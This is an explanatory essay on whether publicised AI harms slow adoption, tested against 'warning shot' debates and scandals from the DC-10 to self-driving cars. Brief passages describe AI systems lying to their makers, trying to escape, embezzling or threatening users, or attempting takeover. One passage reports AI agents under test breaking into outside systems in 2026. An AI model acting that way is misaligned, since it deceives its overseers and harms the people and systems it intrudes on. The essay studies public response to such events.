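# Does public knowledge of AI-caused harm change adoption, and what that means for warning shots

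## What is a warning shot, and how would one tell whether it worked?

In writing about AI safety, a warning shot is an event, caused by an AI system, that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act on it. The phrase comes from soldiers and ships' crews, who fire a shot meant to miss so that the other side will stop. People who worry about advanced AI began using the phrase because many of them hope that a visible but survivable disaster will make users and governments more careful before a worse one happens.

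Past cases can help show whether that hope is reasonable. AI systems and older technologies have already harmed people in public, and researchers can often look up what users and lawmakers did afterwards. These records need careful reading, because user numbers can fall for unrelated reasons, and a harm can have a large effect on a product even if its user numbers never fall.

### Where the term comes from

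Writers on global catastrophes used the phrase "warning shot" before it had much to do with AI. In GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), Nick Beckstead asked whether a disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people would damage humanity's prospects in the very long run. He had heard people argue that it might improve them, because the survivors would take it as a warning shot and prepare properly for something that could kill everyone. Beckstead was doubtful, mainly because people draw narrow lessons. He pointed out that biosecurity advocates still cite the 1918 influenza pandemic, but that it has done much less to warn people about nuclear weapons. The same worry applies to AI, since a fatal crash by a self-driving car may teach people only about self-driving cars.

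In *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) gave an early AI-specific definition of a warning shot as an event that would change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who dismissed existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that it ends humanity or permanently ruins its future. His example was an AI as clever as a very smart politician that tries to take over the world and gets as far as taking over North Korea before someone stops it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that this was a high bar, which COVID-19 probably would not meet for pandemics and perhaps no event would ever meet for any existential risk. He expected a series of lesser failures, such as AI systems embezzling from their employers or threatening their users, with an occasional high-profile blow-up.

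Kokotajlo's definition counts an event as a warning shot only once it has changed minds. This makes it hard to test whether warning shots change minds, because they do so by definition and events that changed nothing are left out of the sample. Such definitions are common. The *Warning shot* entry on the wiki of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where much of this debate takes place, reserves the term for a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk by making people more concerned. It uses "warning sign" for anything that raises concern, including a persuasive book, and "fire alarm" for a sign that makes the danger common knowledge. It adds that people often mix up the terms. Defining a warning shot by its cause and the danger it exposes avoids the circularity, because it leaves open whether anybody responds.

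Some hopes for warning shots are more ambitious than others. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to build human-level AI, describes a common prediction that a limited disaster will be a "Chernobyl moment" and set off global cooperation, but argues that it probably would not. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recall a more modest hope in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that around 2010, people would say the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. In their view, the world has since seen such things happen and reacted with indifference.

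AI companies now use the phrase too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the company's own part in the 2026 break-ins a warning shot "for us and for the world". In these break-ins, which companies began to disclose in July 2026, AI agents under test entered outside computer systems. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by browsing the web or running code.

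### Incidents and adoption

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it. Most incidents reveal no larger danger, so few are candidates for a warning shot. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, defines "AI incident" more narrowly, as an event that causes harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property or the environment. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly have led to such harm. The wider definition of an incident suits the present question better because a near miss can warn people of a danger without harming anyone.

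The AI Incident Database, a public archive that includes near misses, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The annual count had stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD's monitor, which automatically scans news in many languages, reached a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026. Both counts depend on publicity. The database leans towards English-language media and high-visibility cases, and the monitor can detect only what journalists cover. This would be a serious flaw in an estimate of AI's total harm, but it matters less here because a harm that nobody reported cannot have put off the public at large. Comparisons between years are still risky, because journalists may just be writing more about AI.

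Adoption means how many people or organisations use a technology, and how much they use it. Different ways of counting it give very different results. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*, a summary of the same Stanford report, says that generative AI reached 53 percent of the population within three years and that 88 percent of surveyed firms had adopted AI in some form. The second figure can include a firm where only one department uses AI. Neither figure measures how much anyone uses the technology, so a person who stops asking a chatbot about her health but still has it check her spelling would be counted as a user throughout.

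Incidents and adoption have risen together, but more use produces more incidents, so both would rise even if every scandal drove some people away. Their joint rise therefore doesn't show that known harms fail to deter people.

### From the event to its effect

Public knowledge of a harm can have two effects, and either can happen without the other. Users may leave or use the product less, which would show up in usage and sales records. Governments or companies may change the rules, which would show up in statutes, court orders and company policies. The product then changes for everyone, including people who never heard of the harm.

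A case from 2020 shows the second route. A Twitter user posted two very long images with Barack Obama's face at one end and the face of Mitch McConnell, a white Republican senator, at the other. Twitter's cropping algorithm had to select one face to show, and it selected McConnell's both times. The post went viral, and other people repeated the test with their own pictures, including some of characters from *The Simpsons*. Twitter soon announced that it would drop the algorithm and that it had been wrong to let any algorithm make that choice. Nobody had to close an account to bring this about. Shaffer Shane (2023) uses the case in *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'* to argue that people make incidents rather than find them. Somebody has to point out a fault that was invisible before, get others to look at it, and persuade them that it is a harm.

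That argument covers the early steps of a longer process. For an event to have a lasting effect, people must notice it, blame it on AI, change their beliefs, and then change their behaviour or their policy, and the change must hold.

Press attention to AI harms is scarce and uneven. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts press reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and finds that the share of coverage grows for some themes, fluctuates for others, and declines for the rest. Reporters can lose interest in a harm while it is still happening.

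People don't always blame the AI when it causes harm. After seeing the Twitter screenshots, people blamed the algorithm itself for the racism, and Shaffer Shane thinks this helped because it made removing the algorithm the obvious remedy. The public may instead blame the human who should have been watching the road after a car crash, or blame the criminal after a fraud and ask for more policing. If people blame one company, they have a reason to switch brands but no particular reason to distrust the technology.

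An event changes a person's beliefs only if it surprises them. Someone who already expected chatbots to give bad advice learns little from one more case, however shocking the details.

Believing that a product is harmful can change people's behaviour quickly or hardly at all. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms people. Where this tendency is strong, one visible mistake may be enough to make people stop using a product. In a collective trap, by contrast, each person uses a product because others do, though many would prefer that nobody used it. These users can become fully convinced of the harm and still keep using the product, because leaving on their own would cut them off from their contacts and the product would still exist.

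A warning shot can lead to new policy by acting as what political scientists call a focusing event, a sudden, widely noticed harm that pushes an issue onto the political agenda. Passing a law usually also takes a policy window, a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. A disaster can supply the problem and perhaps the will, but somebody must already have written the proposal.

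An opinion poll that finds alarm after a disaster is therefore evidence only for the steps of the chain up to belief, but people often read such polls as evidence for the whole chain.

### Measuring the effect

Polls also ask people what they do or plan to do, but this stated behaviour can differ from actual behaviour, which is what usage or sales records show. With AI the gap is wide even when nothing alarming has happened. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) asked people what they used chatbots for and then examined their donated chat histories. "Decision-maker" ranked third among the roles people reported giving the chatbot but first in the histories, while "deliberator" ranked second in the reports but second to last in the histories. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared how people said they would like to do a set of small tasks with how often people actually used AI for them. Actual use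 was higher in all four categories of task, and the mismatch was most common on easy tasks. For example, almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54 percent did.

Embarrassment may explain part of the gap. *Co-Writing with AI* (2026), a study of how students write their assignments, warns that surveys may understate AI use because people hide it to seem competent or to avoid disapproval. If they always hid the same amount, the error would cancel out and do little harm to a comparison of surveys before and after an incident. But a scandal is likely to make AI use more embarrassing to admit, so reported use could fall while actual use stayed the same. None of these three studies involved a scandal, so the size of that shift is unknown.

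Usage records are better evidence, but they are of little use without an estimate of how usage would have changed without the scandal. Suppose a service with 100 million users has been growing by 10 percent a month, but grows by only 6 percent in the month of a scandal. It ends the month with 106 million users, 4 million fewer than it would otherwise have had. Many of those 4 million may be people who would have joined but didn't, so they never had an account to close. Rising use therefore does not by itself prove that a harm had no effect. AI products have mostly been growing fast, so their use can keep rising even when a scandal slows adoption.

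The 110 million is a counterfactual, meaning what use (or, on the other route, policy) would have been without the incident. Nobody can observe it, so the estimated loss is only as accurate as the guess behind it. Growth tends to slow as a service runs out of new people to reach. If this service would have grown only 7 percent that month without the scandal, it lost 1 million users because of it, and if it would have grown 6 percent, it lost none. The guess is even harder to make if Christiano was right to expect a run of failures, because there may then be no month without an incident to use as a baseline.

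Comparing the service with a similar one that had no scandal gives a more reliable estimate. Suppose a rival of the same size had also been growing by 10 percent, and its growth slipped to 8 percent in the same month because universities had closed for the summer. Then the scandal probably didn't cause two of the four percentage points of lost growth, and the estimated loss shrinks to 2 million. But the scandal may have affected the rival too. This is called spillover, the effect of one product's failure on rival products or on the whole technology. If users who leave sign up with the rival, its growth rises and the scandal looks more damaging than it was. If the news puts people off chatbots in general, the rival's growth also falls, and the comparison hides part of the damage.

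Spillover also determines how much a company's loss of users matters to someone hoping for caution. If 3 million of the 4 million users lost in the earlier example joined the rival, the technology as a whole lost only 1 million. This makes no difference to the company's shareholders, but for anyone who wanted the public to back away from the technology, only a quarter of the loss counts.

The measured effect also depends on how long researchers keep counting. If the service returns to 10 percent growth the following month, its growth rate will have fully recovered, but its number of users will remain 3.6 percent below where it would have been. After a year of normal growth, that gap will have widened from 4 million users to about 12.5 million. To close it in a single month, the service would have to grow by a little over 14 percent. That could well happen if people had only put off joining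 until public attention faded, and a researcher who stopped counting after the first month would then have mistaken these delayed sign-ups for lost users.

Most of these problems also arise on the policy route, where there is usually less data. A minister's promise after a disaster is stated behaviour, while passing and enforcing a law is actual behaviour. A government may have been drafting the law for years before the disaster that appears to have caused it. Legislators can also repeal a rule, or cut funding for the agency that enforces it, once the disaster is out of the news. And researchers can seldom find a comparison country that differs only in not having had the disaster.

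## Do customers leave after a product scandal?

Companies outside AI have a much longer history of harming or deceiving their customers, and a few of their scandals can be studied using good sales records and an obvious comparison product. In most of the cases researchers have measured, some customers left and then came back within weeks or months. Volkswagen and cigarettes fit this pattern less well.

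How much a case shows about customers' reactions depends on what alternatives they had. A traveller who distrusts one aircraft can book a flight on another, but a smoker in 1955 who wanted nicotine had little else to buy. People may also care less about dangers to strangers than to themselves. And if a regulator withdraws the product immediately, sales figures can't show whether customers would have left on their own.

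### Two DC-10 crashes

Air crashes make a good test because the danger falls on the passenger and most busy routes offer a choice of aircraft. On 25 May 1979 an engine broke off the wing of a DC-10, a jet made by McDonnell Douglas, just after takeoff from Chicago. The crash killed all 271 people on board and two on the ground. The US regulator then grounded the DC-10 for 37 days, so bookings during that period are no guide to whether passengers still trusted it.

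Barnett and LoFaso (1983), in *After the Crash*, studied what passengers did once they could choose the DC-10 again. They used market-share data from the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, to test whether airlines flying the DC-10 lost passengers to airlines flying other aircraft. They also devised a correction for changes that could distort a before-and-after comparison, such as a rival's new timetable. They found no detectable resistance to the DC-10 less than a year after the crash. Fares on any one route were fixed at the time, as Zhang (2020) points out in *A Statistical Analysis of the Potential Impact of Boeing 737 MAX Crashes*, so airlines could not have hidden the fear by discounting. But the post-crash figures came from six to nine months after the crash, so they don't show how many people stayed away at first.

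A second crash helps fill that gap. In July 1989 a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, killing more than 100 people, and this time the regulator left the plane in service. Barnett, Menighetti and Prete tracked reservations at travel agencies in five states for *The Market Response to the Sioux City DC‐10 Crash* (1992). In the first few weeks, more than a third of the travellers who would normally have booked a DC-10 chose another aircraft. Within two months, DC-10 bookings were back to within 10 percent of the level expected without the crash. The researchers found no sign that airlines had cut DC-10 fares to win people back.

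The Sioux City crash may be the clearest case. Passengers' own safety was at stake, they could usually take another flight on the same route, and no official made the choice for them. They reacted strongly, but most of the reaction was over by the autumn, so a study that began six months after the crash would have missed nearly all of it.

Nervous passengers may still fly if fares are lower, so passenger counts alone can miss a drop in demand. *Post-crash airline pricing* (Zotova, 2017) compared changes in Alaska Airlines' domestic fares with changes in its competitors' fares after Alaska's Flight 261 crashed in 2000. Alaska's fares fell relative to its competitors', but only in the months right after the crash, so some passengers apparently needed a discount for a while.

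Airlines took longer to return to the DC-10 than their passengers did. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reports that Alitalia cancelled an order for six immediately after the 1979 crash and that American Airlines gave up options on three. By late spring 1980, four other carriers, including Singapore Airlines, had announced plans to remove large parts of their DC-10 fleets. McDonnell Douglas delivered 41 of the planes in 1980, 25 in 1981 and 11 in 1982. The company's president blamed the crash for "at least some" of the lost sales. The crash does not explain the whole fall, because two more fatal DC-10 accidents in late 1979 probably hurt sales too, and a recession in the early 1980s made any airliner harder to sell.

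Still, the difference between passengers and airlines makes sense. An airline commits to a plane for decades and has to defend the purchase to other people, while a passenger commits for a few hours and can choose again next time. According to a US diplomatic cable, Turkish Airlines felt unable to justify buying the DC-10 during the controversy, which is different from believing the plane was unsafe. An organisation that buys on behalf of many users may therefore react to a scandal that the users soon stop thinking about.

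### What travellers said about the 737 MAX, and what they booked

Two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the plane after the second crash, and the US regulator didn't clear it to fly again until November 2020. While it was grounded, pollsters could ask people about the MAX, but passengers couldn't choose whether to fly on one.

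Before Boeing's MAX returned to service, surveys suggested that many travellers would avoid it. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported a survey by the travel consultant Henry Harteveldt in which at least 20 percent of US travellers said they would definitely avoid the plane in its first six months back, and more than 40 percent said they would take a more expensive or less convenient flight to stay off it. In an Ipsos (2020) poll of 1,005 Americans shortly before the plane returned, 26 percent said they were likely to fly on a MAX right away, and 37 percent said they were likely to once it had been back in the air for six months.

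American Airlines returned the MAX to service between Miami and New York on 29 December 2020. It told passengers which plane they would be on and let them switch for free. Thirteen of the first 14 flights were more than 90 percent full, according to the travel news site Skift (2021), compared with an average of 65 percent for the airline in the first nine months of 2020. These full flights are weaker evidence than they look, because it was New Year's week, some of the first passengers were officials and aviation enthusiasts, and few people change a holiday they have already booked because of the type of jet. Harteveldt thought that anyone who wanted to avoid the MAX would do so while booking.

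Zhang had already looked at bookings in a master's thesis that Barnett supervised at MIT. In March and April 2020, several months before the MAX was then due to return, Zhang counted occupied seats on online seat maps for American Airlines' route from Miami to New York and Air Canada's route from Calgary to Toronto. Both airlines planned to keep their timetables and switch some flights to the MAX, so Zhang could compare the same flights before and after the planned switch. On American's route, the flights due to switch had 51.4 percent of the booked seats before the switch date and 50.1 percent after it. On Air Canada's route, that share rose from 15 to 21 percent. Chance could easily explain either change.

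Zhang's data could not rule out a small boycott. After adjusting for price and day of the week, Zhang estimated that 3.6 percent of the American route's passengers chose other flights because of the MAX, or about 7 percent of those who would otherwise have flown on it. The estimate was only weakly significant. The sample was tiny, some people with tickets had not yet picked a seat, and people who book months ahead may differ from other travellers. Still, the data make it unlikely that there was anything close to the mass avoidance people had described to pollsters.

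Half a year after the MAX returned, *The 737 Max Is Back* (Russell and Unnikrishnan, 2021) reported that most people flying on the plane didn't know it was a MAX. The polls had partly created the alarm they measured, because pollsters told people about the plane's safety problems, which booking sites don't do. In the December 2020 poll, only 39 percent of adults were familiar with the two crashes, but 57 percent said they were unlikely to fly on the plane after being told about its safety problems (Reuters, via Skift). Ipsos also asked people to rank nine considerations in buying a ticket, and 64 percent put the maker and model of the plane among the last three.

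In one survey, the investment bank UBS found that 70 percent of people would hesitate to book a MAX. But AVweb's *Flying Public Has Mixed View Of The 737 MAX* reports that UBS estimated only around 3 percent would avoid the plane, given how people actually book.

The same gap between what people said and what they did appeared after a scandal unrelated to crashes. In 2017, officers dragged a passenger off a United Airlines plane, leaving him bloodied. In a poll, 44 percent of people who knew about the incident said they would pay 30 percent more and take a connecting flight rather than fly United nonstop, but United's traffic and profits rose. Barnett recounts the episode in *When Boeing's 737 MAX Returns to the Skies* (INFORMS, 2020), where he correctly predicted that the MAX would fly full.

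He also gives two counterexamples. Southwest Airlines estimated that it lost $100 million in revenue in 2018 after an engine exploded and killed one passenger. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US air traffic was still 9 percent lower in August 2002 than a year before. Since traffic had been growing by 4.3 percent a year, Barnett puts the real loss at 13 percent. Some of that must have come from the recession and the long queues at security, but the drop was far larger and longer-lasting than any in the DC-10 data.

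Barnett's explanation is that passengers in 2001 and 2018 could fear that the same thing might happen again at any time, whereas regulators would let the MAX fly only once experts agreed it was fixed. If he is right, grounding a plane does more than interrupt its sales, because people take the end of the grounding as a sign that the danger has passed. The explanation fits Sioux City less well, since passengers returned after that crash even though the plane hadn't been grounded. Perhaps a few weeks of uneventful flights were enough to reassure them.

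The MAX had another accident in January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in flight and regulators grounded one version of the jet for several weeks. The travel site Kayak lets people filter out the MAX when they search for flights, and Good Morning America reported that use of the filter rose to 15 times its usual level in the following days. This is a change in actual behaviour, but the number of people using the filter may still have been small. Morning Consult's *Trust in Boeing Continues to Dip, but It's Not Impacting Airlines* (2024) put Boeing's net trust rating among US adults at 9 points in February, down 16 since December, while trust in airlines recovered slightly.

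Alaska's managers noticed customers booking with other airlines, according to Skift's *Alaska Reports Strong Quarter Fueled by Business Travel Surge*, but business travel revenue still grew by 22 percent. Alaska Air Group (2024) reported record first-quarter revenue of $2.2 billion. Like the chatbot service in the earlier example, the airline could have lost customers and still grown, and nobody has published a figure for how much higher its revenue would have been if those customers had stayed.

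### When the damage is already done

The victim of a data breach gains much less by leaving than a traveller does by avoiding a dangerous plane, because the thieves already have the data. In *When the Data Are Out*, Turjeman and Feinberg studied 43,000 paying male users of a matchmaking site for extramarital affairs. All were in the United States, and about two thirds were married or otherwise attached. Hackers had taken the personal information of every user of the site, including credit card details and sexual preferences.

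The hackers took everyone's data on the same day, so there were no unaffected users for comparison. Comparing each man's activity before and after the breach would not have been enough either, because people use such sites differently as the weeks go by. Turjeman and Feinberg therefore matched users by how long they had been members. For example, to estimate what a man in his fifth week would have done without the breach, they could look at similar men who had joined earlier and reached their fifth week before it happened.

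After the announcement, users were less likely than these earlier members to search the site or send messages, and much more likely to delete their photos. By the third week, activity showed signs of returning to normal. Michigan News' *Data breaches* (2019), an account from the researchers' university, describes the average drop in activity as "surprisingly modest" given the nature of the site and the media storm. Photo deletions surged in the first week, and married men reacted more strongly than single men. Men whose photos were visible only on request reacted less, possibly because they mistakenly thought the private setting had protected them.

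No regulator closed the site, and users could have joined a competitor, though a site like this is little use without other members. This complicates the estimate because, as Turjeman and Feinberg acknowledge, one user's reaction to the breach can affect another's. A man may have sent fewer messages partly because he was getting fewer replies. The results also cover only existing members, who had already paid to join, and not people the breach deterred from joining. The distinction between existing and potential users also matters for Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, when users had even more contacts to lose by leaving.

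Deleting photos was probably a more sensible response than leaving, because it took little effort and made users harder to identify from then on. A study that counted only cancelled accounts would have missed this response.

### Volkswagen and the other German makers

In September 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The pollution mostly endangered people other than the owners, since everybody near a road breathes the exhaust. But the owners also had reason to be angry, because the company had lied to them and their cars were suddenly hard to sell.

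Volkswagen stopped selling new diesels in the United States almost at once, so its American sales are poor evidence of what customers wanted. BMW and Mercedes-Benz sales are more informative because their cars stayed on the market and regulators had not accused either company in the original announcement.

Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, measured the spillover onto these other German makers. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in these makers' sales after the scandal with the change at non-German carmakers. They combined this with a model of how buyers weigh price against a car's features to express the lost reputation in dollars. Buyers behaved as if the average car from a German maker other than Volkswagen had become worth $2,057 less, and the researchers estimated that this cut those makers' annual sales by 34.6 percent.

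An effect of 34.6 percent is enormous for companies that had not been caught doing anything, and it is hard to see in the raw sales figures. BMW's US sales fell by about a tenth in 2016, while those of Mercedes-Benz hardly changed. The 34.6 percent is measured against an estimate of what sales would have been without the scandal, and the German makers would have needed a remarkable year to reach that estimate in a flat car market. The scandal may well have hurt their sales, but a loss of a third seems less plausible.

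Buyers could sensibly punish BMW for what Volkswagen did, because German carmakers had long relied on a shared reputation for engineering. A buyer who stops believing in that reputation has less reason to choose any of them. The suspicion that other German carmakers had cheated also had some basis. In 2020 Daimler, which then owned Mercedes-Benz, agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle US claims that it had cheated on emissions tests for its own diesels.

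Americans went on buying about as many cars as before, so the drivers who turned away from German brands presumably bought other cars. The argument that the scandal damaged diesel technology is stronger. Diesels made up about half of new car sales in western Europe in 2015 and less than a third by 2019. Petrol cars were a close substitute, so buyers could easily switch. But cities were also announcing bans on older diesels in those years, and some governments were changing their taxes. Nobody can tell from the market share alone how many buyers were disgusted by the cheating and how many were worried about bans in cities such as Stuttgart.

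Volkswagen sold more vehicles worldwide than any other carmaker in 2016, helped greatly by its sales in China, where it sold hardly any diesels.

### Cigarettes

Cigarettes harm mainly the person who buys them, and no regulator in the United States ever took them off sale, so smokers could choose whether to quit. But many were addicted, and cigarettes had no close substitute. News of the danger also reached everyone at about the same time, so there is no unaffected group for comparison, and the evidence is mostly a long series of consumption figures.

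Research linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in 1950 and reached the wider public over the next three years, through magazine articles and an experiment in which tobacco tar gave mice tumours. According to US Department of Agriculture estimates, Americans smoked about 3,890 cigarettes per adult in 1952 and 3,550 in 1954, a fall of about 9 percent. By 1963 consumption had risen to about 4,350, well above the 1952 level.

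Many smokers switched to filter cigarettes, which grew from about 1 percent of the American market in 1950 to about half in 1960, helped by advertising that presented them as milder or cleaner. The filters did little to protect smokers, but by selling them the industry gave worried customers a way to respond to the news without smoking less.

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General, the government's leading spokesman on public health, published a report concluding that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Consumption per adult fell by about 3.5 percent that year and regained most of the loss by 1966. This small net drop probably understates the report's effect, because consumption had been rising before it. If consumption had kept growing at its average rate since 1950, Americans would have smoked about 6 percent more in 1966 than they did. At the average rate since 1954, the gap would be nearer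 8 percent, though that rate includes the recovery from the first scare.

Consumption per adult never again reached its 1963 level, and by 2000 it had fallen by more than half. Warning labels, advertising restrictions, higher taxes and smoke-free workplaces all contributed to the decline. The report deserves part of the credit, because several of those policies were based on the medical case against smoking that it had made official.

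### How far the pattern goes

Customers seem to react most sharply when the danger is personal and easy to avoid, as it was for those who switched away from the DC-10 in 1989. The reaction also tends to fade quickly. It lasts longer where people have reason to think the danger remains, which may explain the slump in flying after 2001. But a continuing danger does not always bring a quick response, and smoking did not collapse in 1964. The Volkswagen case suggests that people may also react to dangers that don't threaten them personally, but Volkswagen's customers had also been cheated, and the study cannot easily separate their concern for other people's lungs from their anger at being lied to.

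Switching to another plane or car brand is a much smaller step than giving up the technology. Most passengers who avoided the DC-10 still flew, and former BMW customers still drove. Only smokers had to give up the whole product to escape the danger, and they were the slowest to act.

Researchers also choose scandals big enough to study. A crash that kills hundreds of people gets far more attention than a typical product fault, so the usual loss of customers is probably smaller than these cases suggest. There may also be an opposite bias, because if customers abandon a product completely, its maker may withdraw it before anyone can study a recovery. The studies would then include too many products that survived.

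Groundings and recalls also make customers' reactions harder to interpret. They block purchases that customers might still have made, and people can feel reassured when they end, so a quick recovery may show trust in the regulator more than indifference to the danger. Sioux City, the hacked matchmaking site and cigarettes avoid this problem because the product stayed available throughout. The reactions to the Sioux City crash and the matchmaking hack had mostly faded within two months, so regulators were probably not the only reason for the recoveries elsewhere.

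## Did deaths slow the adoption of self-driving cars?

Most people who distrusted self-driving cars in 2018 had never had the chance to ride in one, so their distrust could be measured almost only through polls. Passengers who distrusted the DC-10, by contrast, could book another plane, and booking records show how many did. Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in several American cities, and California publishes ride counts. But the largest drops in service so far came from decisions by companies and regulators rather than by riders.

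### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was probably the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong. Federal investigators later found that the software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, and that the employee had been looking at her phone. People who heard about the case could therefore blame the technology, Uber or the employee.

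*Automated Vehicle Failure* (Tapiro, Wyman and colleagues, 2022) compared survey answers from 1,409 American adults, some of whom responded before the crash and the rest after it. The survey happened to have opened about two weeks before the crash, and it ran until 30 April. People's general impression of self-driving cars, trust in them, acceptance of them and sense of safety all dropped significantly. The first three returned to their earlier levels about a month after the crash, but the sense of safety had not recovered when the survey closed, so nobody knows how long that effect lasted. Because different people answered before and after, the comparison is less reliable than one that followed the same people.

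The motoring association AAA regularly asks American drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reported that 63 percent said yes in December 2017 and 73 percent in April 2018, a few weeks after Herzberg's death. Among millennials the figure rose from 49 to 64 percent. Two polls of about a thousand people each can differ by around four points through chance alone, so the rise was probably real. But AAA had found 78 percent afraid in early 2017, so fewer drivers were afraid just after the death than a year earlier, and the unexplained drop during 2017 was larger than the rise after the crash.

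Sentiment on Twitter changed much more. *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology* (Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues, 2021) covers 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after the Tempe crash and a fatal Tesla crash in the same month. The share of tweets that were negative rose from 14 to 46 percent for those about self-driving technology and from 19 to 30 percent for those about Uber.

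The polls are a better guide than the tweets to what the public believed. Someone who shares a headline about a death is likely to be counted as tweeting negatively even if their opinion hasn't changed, and people who had never tweeted about self-driving cars presumably joined in after the crash. A 15-day window is also too short to show the recovery that Tapiro and colleagues found.

### A smaller reaction to an earlier death

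In May 2016 a Tesla driver died in Florida when his car hit a truck while running on Autopilot, a system that steers and brakes but requires the driver to supervise. The death became public on 30 June. Lienert's *Effect of Tesla Crash on Public Views of Driverless Cars* describes a mid-July survey in which interest in self-driving was about three percentage points lower than six weeks earlier, and awareness of the technology was about ten points higher. A second survey, by the Boston Consulting Group, found no significant change in opinion over the year. AAA's figure was the same in early 2017 as a year earlier, according to Fortune (2017), so the death had no lasting effect that AAA could detect.

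Soon after the Tempe crash, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *Uber's Fatal Crash* that the difference arose because "few people use Autopilot" but almost everyone is a pedestrian. The Tesla driver had bought the car and switched the system on, while Herzberg had not agreed to anything. This fits the earlier finding that people react most when a danger is personal, though two deaths are too few to test it.

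Many Americans were also wary of driverless cars before Herzberg died. In May 2017, ten months earlier, 56 percent said they would not want to ride in one and 54 percent were at least somewhat worried about the technology, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans had concerns about self-driving cars before fatal Arizona accident*. 87 percent favoured requiring a person in the driver's seat who could take over.

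Polls of the whole population can understate a crash's effect because they include people who had already decided not to ride. In AAA's December 2017 poll, 37 percent of drivers were not afraid to ride in a self-driving car. By April, 27 percent were not. If the crash caused the drop, it frightened more than a quarter of the drivers who hadn't already been afraid, and they were the likeliest future customers.

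### How much should one death change an estimate?

Smith also noted that American roads see about one death for every 100 million miles driven, and that self-driving cars had driven far less than that by 2018. A death after so few miles looks alarming, but one event is weak evidence. We can weigh these two considerations with a standard statistical method.

Suppose a person is unsure how many deaths self-driving cars cause per mile. The person can express this uncertainty as a Gamma(*a*, *b*) distribution, which spreads belief over all the possible rates and has an average of *a*/*b*. The two numbers work like a record of past driving, as if the person had already seen *a* deaths in *b* miles. If the cars then cause *k* deaths in *m* miles, and deaths occur independently at a constant rate, the new expected rate is

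$$\frac{a+k}{b+m}$$

The following numbers are made up for illustration. The person starts with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 10 million miles, which gives an expected rate of 1 death per 100 million miles, about the same as for human drivers. Because *b* is small, this estimate is little more than a guess.

| What the person has seen | Calculation | Expected deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.1 / 10 million | 1.0 |
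| One death in 3 million miles | 1.1 / 13 million | about 8.5 |
| Two deaths in 200 million miles | 2.1 / 210 million | 1.0 |
| A third death straight afterwards | 3.1 / 210 million | about 1.5 |

An early death multiplies the estimate by more than eight, while a death after 200 million miles raises it by only 50%. If people learn this way, they will react much less to an accident once a technology has a long record. The robotaxi company Waymo drove 33 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

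The size of the early jump depends on how confident the person was beforehand. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 100 million miles, the starting estimate is still 1 death per 100 million miles, but one death in 3 million miles raises it only to about 1.9. Two people could therefore respond to Tempe very differently without either making a mistake.

The formula also doesn't explain why trust recovered so quickly in 2018. After one death in 3 million miles, the first person would need to see another 97 million miles without a death before the estimate fell back to 1 per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars drove far less than that in the month after the Tempe crash, and Uber's weren't driving at all. Trust must have recovered for some other reason. People may have stopped thinking about the crash, or decided that Uber or its employee was at fault. Someone who keeps a separate estimate for each company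 would have no reason to trust Waymo less because of Uber. Algorithm aversion, however, would make people less forgiving.

### Uber and Cruise leave the road

Uber stopped its self-driving tests in Tempe, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto after the crash. Arizona's governor then suspended the company's permission to test in the state. Uber closed its Arizona operation in May 2018, resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December with a much smaller programme, and sold its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, two years later.

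The death clearly delayed Uber's programme by most of a year. It is harder to tell whether it also caused the sale, because the unit was losing a great deal of money and the pandemic had sharply reduced Uber's main business. Riders played almost no part in the delay or the sale. Uber has since returned to the technology as a customer, and its app can send people a Waymo car in Austin and Atlanta.

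On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country two days later, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

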